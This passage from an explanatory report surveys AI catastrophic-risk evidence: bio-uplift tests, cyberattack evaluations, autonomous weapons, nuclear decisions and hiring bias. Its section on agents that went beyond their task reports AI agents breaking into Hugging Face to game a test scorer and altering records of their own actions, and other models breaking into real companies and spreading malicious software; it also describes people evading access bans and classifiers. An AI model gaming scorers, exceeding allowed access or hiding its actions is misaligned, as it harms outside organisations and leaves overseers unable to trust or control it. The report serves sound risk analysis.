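Anthropic uses two thresholds. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. An earlier system card, for Claude Mythos Preview, described tests in which biologists with doctorates planned difficult projects on paper. They scored 0.64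 on average with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, but none of the plans for a catastrophic scenario was fully workable. These results support the view that AI already helps experts with planning, but the tests did not include laboratory work.

The trial at Active Site is some reason for caution about such paper tests. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025 partly because its own trials had found that the model notably helped beginners plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants at Active Site had the same model, among others, but few finished the central tasks. Anthropic may still have been right to act, since it had to decide before anyone had run the laboratory trial, and leaving out safeguards that were needed could have been far worse than adding ones that weren't.

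Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work on pathogens or toxins that could support weapons development. All five involved people in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, who gained access by disguising their location or going through resellers.

In one case Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project, planned for a military research institute, would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and later used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse.

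Another researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such subjects, the researcher used only its weakest ones, and the company judged their help mainly clerical. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a user's entire grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases concerned toxins and venoms, some of which have medical uses, and the classifiers did little to impede them.

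Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) used the phrase "possible biological weapons development", which readers could easily take as a stronger accusation than the company made. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are good evidence that skilled researchers in sensitive fields want these models and will go to some trouble to get them. They also suggest that a ban on accounts may not last a week. They do not show that anyone was making a weapon, or that Claude gave these researchers an ability they lacked.

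Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect people who may have done nothing wrong, so no one else can check its account. It concludes that developers should offer advanced biological abilities only to approved users. The company has an interest in that conclusion, because such rules would favor companies that already monitor their customers over those that publish their models. But Anthropic also makes unflattering admissions in the report, including that it can no longer say, as it did of its 2025 models, that its models are well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

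### The sceptical biologists

Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that models such as Claude have so far had a fairly limited net effect on biological risk, according to Enikos. Other biologists go further and object to the idea of an AI-made supervirus. Claus Wilke, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, does so in an essay quoted by Belshaw, in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. He argues that viruses face basic trade-offs. One strain of influenza is very deadly and another is very contagious, but he sees no good reason to think that AI could design a virus with both properties. He says nobody has done the basic science this would need, which would take long and expensive experiments, and he compares the belief that AI could work it out by thought alone to a religion.

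Wilke's argument is a strong reply to people who expect a superintelligence to invent a perfect plague without doing experiments. However clever a model is, it can't deduce facts that depend on experiments nobody has run. The argument is a weaker reply to Amodei, whose main worry is that an ordinary person could get help with a weapon that experts already know how to make. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people without being a supervirus. AI could also speed up the experiments themselves, if a state or a large laboratory wanted to run them, and Wilke's argument doesn't rule this out.

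A second sceptical argument concerns practical work. In *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence*, the pseudonymous writer eurydicelives points out that making a biological weapon takes many steps, that several fail more than 10 per cent of the time, and that any of them might attract attention. If a project had 20 steps and each worked 90 per cent of the time, all 20 would work on the first try only about 12 per cent of the time. An attacker can try again after a failure, and AI that is good at troubleshooting would make this easier, but the attacker would still need to buy equipment and hide a laboratory.

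The researcher in War on the Rocks accepts much of this but thinks the most dismissive biologists encourage complacency. He believes AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, although they cannot invent a new virus from nothing. He concludes that the main defence against AI-assisted attacks is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, which countries need anyway because such pandemics also arise naturally.

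## Whether AI cyberattacks could reach catastrophic scale

The beginners in the laboratory trial had to carry out an AI model's advice by hand, and most of them failed. Hacking doesn't have this obstacle, because an AI agent can take nearly every step of a break-in on a computer without help. But a cyberattack would be catastrophic only if AI broke into important systems and the break-in caused mass harm. There is now plenty of evidence that AI can break in, but very little that a break-in would kill people on a mass scale.

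### Breaking into a simulated company

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Its simpler tests are puzzles in which a model must exploit a flaw in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

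A real attack takes many such steps in a row, so AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

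A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. With so few attempts, the improvement could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would have got at least six of their nine successes nearly one time in five. There is stronger evidence of improvement from "Cooling Tower", a simulated network with industrial control systems. No model had completed it before, and the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

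AISI also estimates how quickly the length of hacking tasks that models can complete is doubling, with length measured by the time an expert would need. It put the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and these two models solved nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer measure the models' limits.

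The simulated networks are easier to attack than most real ones. They are small, the model starts with access to them, no defenders are watching, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks, but says it cannot tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that defenders had a 5 per cent chance of catching the attacker at each of the 32 steps. Only 19 per cent of attacks would reach the end unnoticed, so a model that succeeded 60 per cent of the time when no one was trying to catch it would now succeed about 12 per cent of the time. That would protect a single company fairly well, but an attacker who used the model against 50 such companies would still take over about six of them, and with AI the extra attempts cost little.

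### People who used AI to break in

The best-documented case of human misuse is an attack on the Mexican government between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. A small group used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine agencies, according to research by the Israeli company Gambit Security, reported by Live Science. The group took 195 million identities with tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* puts the total at about 400 million records. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the number of records is not the number of victims.

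Some details are in dispute. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Mexico's electoral institute had found no breach and that the state of Jalisco denied one. OpenAI said its tools had refused the hacker's requests, while Gambit said ChatGPT had helped when Claude ran into problems. Gambit had a reason to seek attention, since it published the research while announcing $61 million in funding. Cybersecurity Dive notes that the attackers broke into several of the victims' systems manually. Still, Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved, so there is little doubt that someone used Claude this way.

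The known result was a very large theft of data. None of these reports describes a public service that stopped working, and Gambit did not know what, if anything, the attackers had done with the identities.

Other cases in 2026 had similar results. Amazon's researchers found that a small group used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries, according to Claims Journal. In September, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had targeted about 50 organisations, some of which ran critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. The group's AI agents found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in network equipment within a month. In May, Google said it had for the first time seen attackers use AI to find a previously unknown flaw, and one of its analysts told reporters this was probably "the tip of the iceberg", according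 to Semafor.

These attacks show that AI lets a few people attack many organisations quickly. They are weaker evidence about how much destruction AI could cause, because thieves and spies usually want their victims' systems to keep running. A government or armed group might instead use the same access to cause an outage.

### Agents that went beyond their task

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what investigators from METR and Redwood Research found. The agents were taking a hacking test and had already discovered how to produce answers without solving the problems. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. They also altered records of their own actions.

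The damage was limited. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that it had found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. OpenAI's delay in noticing is more worrying. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe, and it did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

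The attack led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so before the library's security system removed it. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident.

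Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, once by guessing a password, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google says that Gemini stopped each time before doing further damage. Meta, which disclosed a breach of its own, said it involved neither an escape from a secure test nor an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google had decided it did not need to tell the public. Google confirmed the break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal wrote about them, so there may be other cases that companies have not disclosed.

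These incidents are not independent. One contractor, Irregular, ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models went astray, and it said the same problem had affected several companies. In Anthropic's case, the instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence about what agents may do, because OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment.

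Anthropic's three models also responded differently to signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Mythos 5 considered that the target might be real but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic thinks this may mean that more advanced models behave better, but warns that three uncontrolled cases cannot show it.

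Preventing these incidents requires different measures from preventing human misuse. A developer can look for suspicious customers and close their accounts, but to prevent incidents caused by its own agents, it has to secure and monitor its tests. The risk of mass harm also differs, because a hostile government may want to shut down a hospital, while an agent trying to pass a test has nothing to gain from doing so. The agent could still shut one down by accident while trying to reach another target.

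### From a break-in to lost services

To cut off power or water, an attacker usually has to get from a utility's office computers into the separate systems, called operational technology, that control its machinery. The attacker must then make the machinery fail despite its safety devices, and keep it from working for longer than staff need to repair it or switch to manual control.

One of the Mexican break-ins reached the beginning of this sequence. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an attack on the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. The attackers had shown no interest in control systems when they entered the office network, but Claude, while mapping the network for them, identified a server that connected the offices to industrial equipment and rated it a valuable target. Claude then tried a long list of passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attackers had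 entered the control systems.

Dragos concludes that current models give attackers no new ability to attack industrial equipment, but make it easier for intruders who know nothing about such equipment to find it. The company sells protection for industrial systems and would gain from a more alarming conclusion, which makes this one more credible. But its evidence ends in February 2026, before Mythos Preview and that model's success on the "Cooling Tower" network.

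An attacker who gets into a power grid's control systems may cause only a short outage. In December 2015, hackers without modern AI cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the power companies' staff restored it within hours, largely by operating switches by hand. A longer blackout would probably require damage to equipment that is slow to replace, or repeated attacks that undid the repairs.

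Hospitals and payment systems are easier to disrupt because they depend more directly on ordinary computers. An attacker who locks a hospital's patient records can delay treatment without touching any machinery. The 2017 WannaCry attack did this across much of England's health service, and Britain's National Audit Office estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. Hospitals can switch to paper records and send emergency patients elsewhere, though sending patients elsewhere works better when neighbouring hospitals are still running. Banks usually keep copies of their records, so a short failure delays payments without wiping out the money. In both cases, the harm depends heavily on how many organisations fail at once and for how long.

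### What NotPetya and CrowdStrike cost

Cyberattacks have already caused widespread damage without advanced AI. In June 2017, NotPetya, destructive software that the American and British governments attribute to the Russian military, spread from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It disabled computers at banks, hospitals and airports in Ukraine, and spread to multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. A White House estimate that Wired published put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

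In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage directly cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The worldwide total was presumably higher.

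Both estimates are well above the $1 billion threshold in the state laws on catastrophic risk. NotPetya cost about ten times that amount, so an AI-assisted attack on this scale would not need to do anything new. Such an attack might still fall outside the laws, because much of the loss in both events came from interrupted business rather than property damage, and because a hacker directing an AI at each target may count as meaningful human oversight.

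The expert survey's threshold of $100 billion is much harder to reach. It would take about ten attacks as costly as NotPetya, or one that spread much further or lasted much longer. AI might make a series of smaller attacks more likely than a single enormous one, since it makes each attempt less expensive. A hundred attacks that each caused $1 billion in damage would do as much harm as one $100 billion attack, but a law that requires the damage to come from a single incident would treat them differently.

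Cyberattacks are even further from causing mass death. A country of 60 million people has roughly 1,600 deaths on an ordinary day. If an attack on its hospitals raised that number by a tenth for a week, about 1,100 more people would die. That is more than 20 times the state laws' threshold of 50, but about a thousandth of the survey's threshold of a million. Even an attack that doubled daily deaths would have to continue for about 20 months to kill a million people. A cyberattack could kill that many only by depriving a very large population of something like water or food for a long time, or by setting off another disaster, such as a war. This is consistent with Amodei's greater fear of biology.

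NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage became so costly because many organisations used the same software. The AISI test measures how well a model can take over one company, which is a poor guide to damage that spreads through shared software. A better warning sign would be a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in products used on millions of computers. The malicious code that Mythos 5 uploaded also spread through a shared library, although it reached only 15 systems. The flaws that the Chinese-speaking group found in network equipment are more worrying than the number of organisations it targeted, because one flaw in a common product can expose all its users.

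### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Narayanan and Kapoor think society has already faced a similar situation. In their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that for years automated tools have been better than people at finding flaws in software. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until it breaks. Symbolic execution engines work out which inputs would lead a program into each part of its code. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals, but defenders had them too and paid for much of their development, so the tools became a normal part of making software safe.

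Narayanan and Kapoor admit that security was worse in the internet's early years. Worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines. Security improved as software companies began paying people who reported flaws, testing their products automatically and fixing them faster. Narayanan and Kapoor think government action could plausibly have reduced the harm in the meantime.

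The comparison has a weakness, because a fuzzer only finds a fault, and a skilled person then has to work out whether it is useful for an attack and carry the attack out. Mythos Preview did all of this in AISI's tests. AI therefore reduces the labour of attacking as well as of finding flaws, so attackers could target a small clinic that nobody previously thought worth the effort.

Finding a flaw also protects nobody until users install the repair. NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had repaired three months earlier. A repair can even help attackers, who can study it to learn what was wrong. If AI speeds up that work, it could put at risk even companies that install repairs fairly quickly. Suppose attackers once needed 60 days and AI reduces that to two. A company that installs repairs after 14 days used to be safe from such attacks, and is now exposed for 12 days.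 A hospital that takes 200 days was already exposed for 140 days and is now exposed for 198.

The evidence from 2026 does not show that either attackers or defenders have gained overall. Attackers stole huge amounts of data from Mexican agencies, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not notice. The defenders' gains are mostly at companies with strong technical staff. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved security professionals only, and said the model had found unknown flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, which Google then repaired. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion with the help of AI, and used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

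Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. The company said this was not an argument against safeguards, but the episode shows that they can hinder defenders. It also gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for making capable models widely available, although attackers can download GLM-5.2 too.

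All of this evidence is skewed in ways that are hard to correct. Attacks that a hospital's software blocks seldom make the news, and AI companies have no record of attackers who run open-weight models on private computers. Data on how soon attackers exploit a flaw after a patch is released, and how long hospitals and utilities take to install the patch, would be better evidence of the balance between attack and defense than a list of well-known incidents.

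So far, the best defensive tools have gone first to organisations that were already well protected. Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of trusted companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, through Project Glasswing, according to Fortune (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor call such efforts important but insufficient. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a city water utility benefits only after someone there installs the update.

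## AI in weapons and nuclear decision-making

An army can adopt AI openly, with public money and its government's approval, whereas the hackers who broke into Mexican agencies had to get around AI companies' rules and the scientists Anthropic banned had to disguise their location. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Closing suspicious accounts does nothing to address military use like this. Amodei's argument about ability and motive doesn't apply either, because several states can already kill millions of people. The worry is that AI will let armed forces attack more targets at once, and so quickly that nobody catches a mistake in time.

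### Selecting and engaging a target

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without a person approving each particular attack. *Selecting* a target means picking a specific person or object to attack from everything the weapon's sensors detect. *Engaging* it means using force, for example by firing at it or flying into it. Someone still decides where to send the weapon and what it should look for, such as tanks of a certain shape, but may not know which tank it will hit or whether a bus will be passing at the time.

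Many weapons that people call autonomous don't select their own targets. A drone pilot who picks out a truck on a screen and lets the software follow it for the last few hundred metres has selected the target. If the pilot instead sends the drone to a stretch of road and the software finds a truck there, the software has selected it. The same camera and chip may allow either, so inspecting the hardware won't show which happened. Diplomats have had trouble with this boundary too. In September 2025 they were still debating how to characterise these weapons and what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

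### One operator for many drones

A small attack drone usually needs a pilot to watch its camera and steer it until it hits something, so an army with 1,000 pilots can have at most 1,000 such drones attacking at once. If software on board can find and follow targets, each pilot might supervise 20 drones, and the same army could have 20,000 attacking at once. The drones would also keep going when jamming cut the radio link, which gives armies a strong reason to want this software even if they don't want to replace pilots.

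The need for pilots also restrains atrocities, because a commander who wants to massacre a town must find enough people willing to do it. A few people could launch drones that need no pilots. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute adds, in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), that individuals and criminal groups can buy or even build autonomous weapons, but not nuclear ones. If she is right, weapons that states develop could end up with the outsiders discussed earlier.

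People still have to make, arm, move and launch the drones, and the other side will shoot many of them down. An attack that killed more than 50 people might take only a few dozen drones. To kill a million people at one death per drone, at least a million drones would have to get through. A large state at war might do that over time, but a small group could not.

### What the current wars show

The best-supported claim is that both Ukrainian and Russian forces have deployed drones that lock onto targets with onboard cameras and computer vision, which The Straits Times attributes to a Reuters report from November 2025. This doesn't establish that the drones choose whom to attack. KPBS reports that people remain in control for now, though from very far away. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few places but not widely, according to WFTV's *Nations agree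 to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

Manufacturers' claims need more caution because "autonomous" is a selling point and can mean only that a drone flies itself to a map reference. Claims of autonomy are also hard to check. In 2021, a United Nations panel wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya, and that their users had programmed them to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not show that any drone had selected a human target by itself. The manufacturer had advertised the drone's machine learning, but the company's chief executive later said that the drone could not attack until an operator pushed a button.

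Software that has been used only in tests is even weaker evidence. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found developers based in Russia had used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones that coordinate with one another. The developers had loaded the software onto real hardware, but only for simulations.

### The people these systems misidentify

Drones that do not select their own targets already kill many civilians. According to KPBS, the UN says drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. AI used to draw up target lists, well before an attack, can add to such deaths by including the wrong person.

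The best-known allegation concerns Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an account by six Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender. They said that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that a sample check had found about one in ten were marked wrongly. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently.

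If the officers' account is accurate, this is a near-term harm much like the faulty hiring software. Testing and monitoring could reduce the errors, but people killed by mistake cannot appeal. The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive law on AI now in use, exempts systems that serve only military purposes. This use of AI could also contribute to killing on a mass scale, because an army that acts on thousands of names can repeat the same error thousands of times. Both people who put present harms first and people who fear catastrophe therefore have reason to care about it.

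People also make such mistakes without AI. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after military staff had watched an aid worker's car for hours and mistaken him for a bomber. A system that made fewer errors than those staff could save lives, but armed forces seldom publish the figures needed to compare them. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), objects to such systems regardless of their error rates. She told KPBS that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is a moral wrong that better technology can't fix.

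### Where AI could enter a nuclear decision

A decision to launch nuclear weapons in response to an attack has roughly four stages, and AI could enter at each.

*Detection* is noticing that something may have been launched. Satellites sense the heat of rocket engines, and radars track objects in flight. AI could help distinguish missiles from clouds, birds and satellites.

*Assessment* is working out what the signal means. AI could combine it with other intelligence, such as troop movements, and estimate whether an attack is under way or about to begin. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* warns about using AI to predict attacks, which is part of what American planners call "left of launch". If software predicts that an enemy is preparing to fire, a government may strike first. Most such predictions would be wrong even if the software were very good, because real attacks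 are so rare. A system that gave a false warning on one day in 1,000 would give about 36 in a century, in which there might be no real attack. Deepfakes could also mislead people at this stage. In a Foreign Affairs essay summarised in Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, Erin Dumbacher imagines one that persuades a leader that an enemy is about to attack.

*Advice* means setting out the leader's options and their likely results. A language model could draft these in seconds, but the leader might not have time to ask what it left out.

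*Launch* is the decision to fire and the order that carries it out. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer if an attack had destroyed the leadership. A government might automate this step to make its threats more believable, since it could no longer back down. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested the idea on more than 100 British members of parliament and 1,000 citizens, according to Fakti's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*. In their scenario, Russia attacks Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. When a machine rather than a person would carry out the threat, citizens were 13 per cent more likely to believe it, and members of parliament were about 9 per cent more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants did not change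 their minds, but the result suggests that a government could gain from automating a launch or pretending that it had.

Scharre and Depp say that nuclear uses of AI are clearly a lower priority for the Pentagon than other uses for now. Their example is AI that helps protect nuclear command systems from hackers, which is very different from AI that advises a president.

### A false alarm with less time to check it

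On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected an error because, as he later explained, a real first strike would hardly have begun with five missiles. Instead of reporting an attack, he waited for other evidence, and none came. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

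Petrov's doubts helped because there was time to act on them. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and ground radar can confirm or contradict a satellite warning within that time. AI could reduce the time for such checks even if it had no role in the launch decision. If one side's AI could find and destroy the other's missile launchers within minutes, the other side would feel pressure to fire before it lost them.

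The counter-argument is that AI would also make false alarms rarer. Software trained on years of satellite images might have recognised the sunlight that caused the 1983 Soviet false alarm. AI could also show a leader sooner what is happening, leaving more time to think. This is plausible, but the extra time would help only if governments used it to check the warning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system gives a serious false alarm once every five years, and that an independent check catches 99 in 100 of them. The check would then miss one about every 500 years. If AI halved the number of false alarms, the check would miss one about every 1,000 years. But if both sides also decided too fast for anyone to complete the check, a false alarm would go uncaught every ten years, even with the improved warning system. A leader might still refuse to launch, as Petrov refused to report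 an attack.

The check must also be independent. If one model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, it may make the same mistake twice. Developers would have to train such a model largely on simulated attacks, because nobody has recorded a real nuclear missile attack. Some false alarms occur even when the sensors work properly. In January 1995 Russian radar correctly detected a rocket off Norway that was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and Russia put its nuclear forces on high alert for about eight minutes.

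Better sensing can be destabilising. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss whether AI could one day make submarines easy to detect underwater. Nuclear submarines deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them all, and a state that lost this protection would have more reason to fire early.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash behave when they play national leaders. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

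The players led two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis, such as a dispute over an alliance or a struggle for resources. On each turn, both assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and then chose their own at the same time. They announced one action but could secretly take another. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

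In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes rather than destroying a country. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation that the accident rule raised to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

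Testing GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have made it seem cautious. In those games it usually held back from nuclear use, and it lost all four against other models. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight against other models.

These results are weak evidence about real decisions. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The games had no real casualties, and a player could win by nuclear escalation. Some instructions included a warning that the player's opportunity might not come again. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour. No people played by the same rules, so the 95 per cent figure has no human baseline. Payne cites a 2024 experiment in which language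 models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but that experiment used a different exercise and older models.

The simulations are most relevant to the stage where AI advises officials. They suggest that a model that recommends restraint in one test may not do so when the question is worded differently. They also give governments reason to test a model under time pressure before any official relies on it.

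### What governments have agreed

Nuclear-armed states have so far kept people in charge of launch decisions. The United States committed to this in 2022, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step. But the agreement covers only the last of the four stages, and a person with a few minutes to act on a machine's assessment may have little real control. It is also hard to verify, because satellite images show missile silos but not software.

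Governments have added little since. Xi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "must never be fought". In their declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, judged that Trump's trip had produced few tangible victories. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported a UN resolution of December 2025 calling for human control of nuclear command systems, but the site is not a careful source and misstates Payne's main result.

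Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further on paper. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to a UN transcript, the convention's expert group agreed in September 2026 on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be binding. In October, 163 states backed a call in the General Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

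The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Nearly 100 states had wanted one, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The United States had proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines. The compromise gives experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

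States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and they might stay out of this one too. For now, each state sets its own limits beyond the existing laws of war. The United States and Britain require appropriate human oversight of autonomous weapons, The Straits Times reports, but neither specifies how long a person must examine a target before approving an attack.

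## What has been measured about bias, false information and other near-term harms

Evidence about AI in a nuclear crisis comes from simulations, because there has been no real case to study. Near-term harms have already happened, so in some cases the evidence for them is better, as people who want to address them first often say. But proof that a harm has occurred doesn't show how common it is, how much of it AI caused, or whether people or older software would have done the same damage. Sceptics ask those questions about AI and biological weapons. For hiring software, deepfakes and fraud, there is good evidence on some of them but surprisingly little on others.

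### Bias in hiring

The employer in the earlier warehouse hiring example compared men and women by their selection-rate ratio, which is one group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group. If 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men pass, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, below the US warning level of 0.8.

A low ratio between two groups' selection rates is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't reveal the cause. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a licence, which 50 of the men and 30 of the women hold. Software that made no mistakes would pass exactly those people, and the ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be 0.6. To reach 0.8 without passing unlicensed women, it would have to reject at least 13 licensed men. Equal selection rates and equal treatment of qualified people are both reasonable definitions of fairness, but no software could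 satisfy both here. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible with one another.

Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing pairs of applicants who differ only in name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with 14 language models. For each of about 6,000 real job advertisements, they created four pairs of applicants with the same education and work history. One applicant in each pair had a name typical of Black Americans and the other had a name typical of White Americans. They then asked the model to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

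GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The 2023 model also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender bias favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

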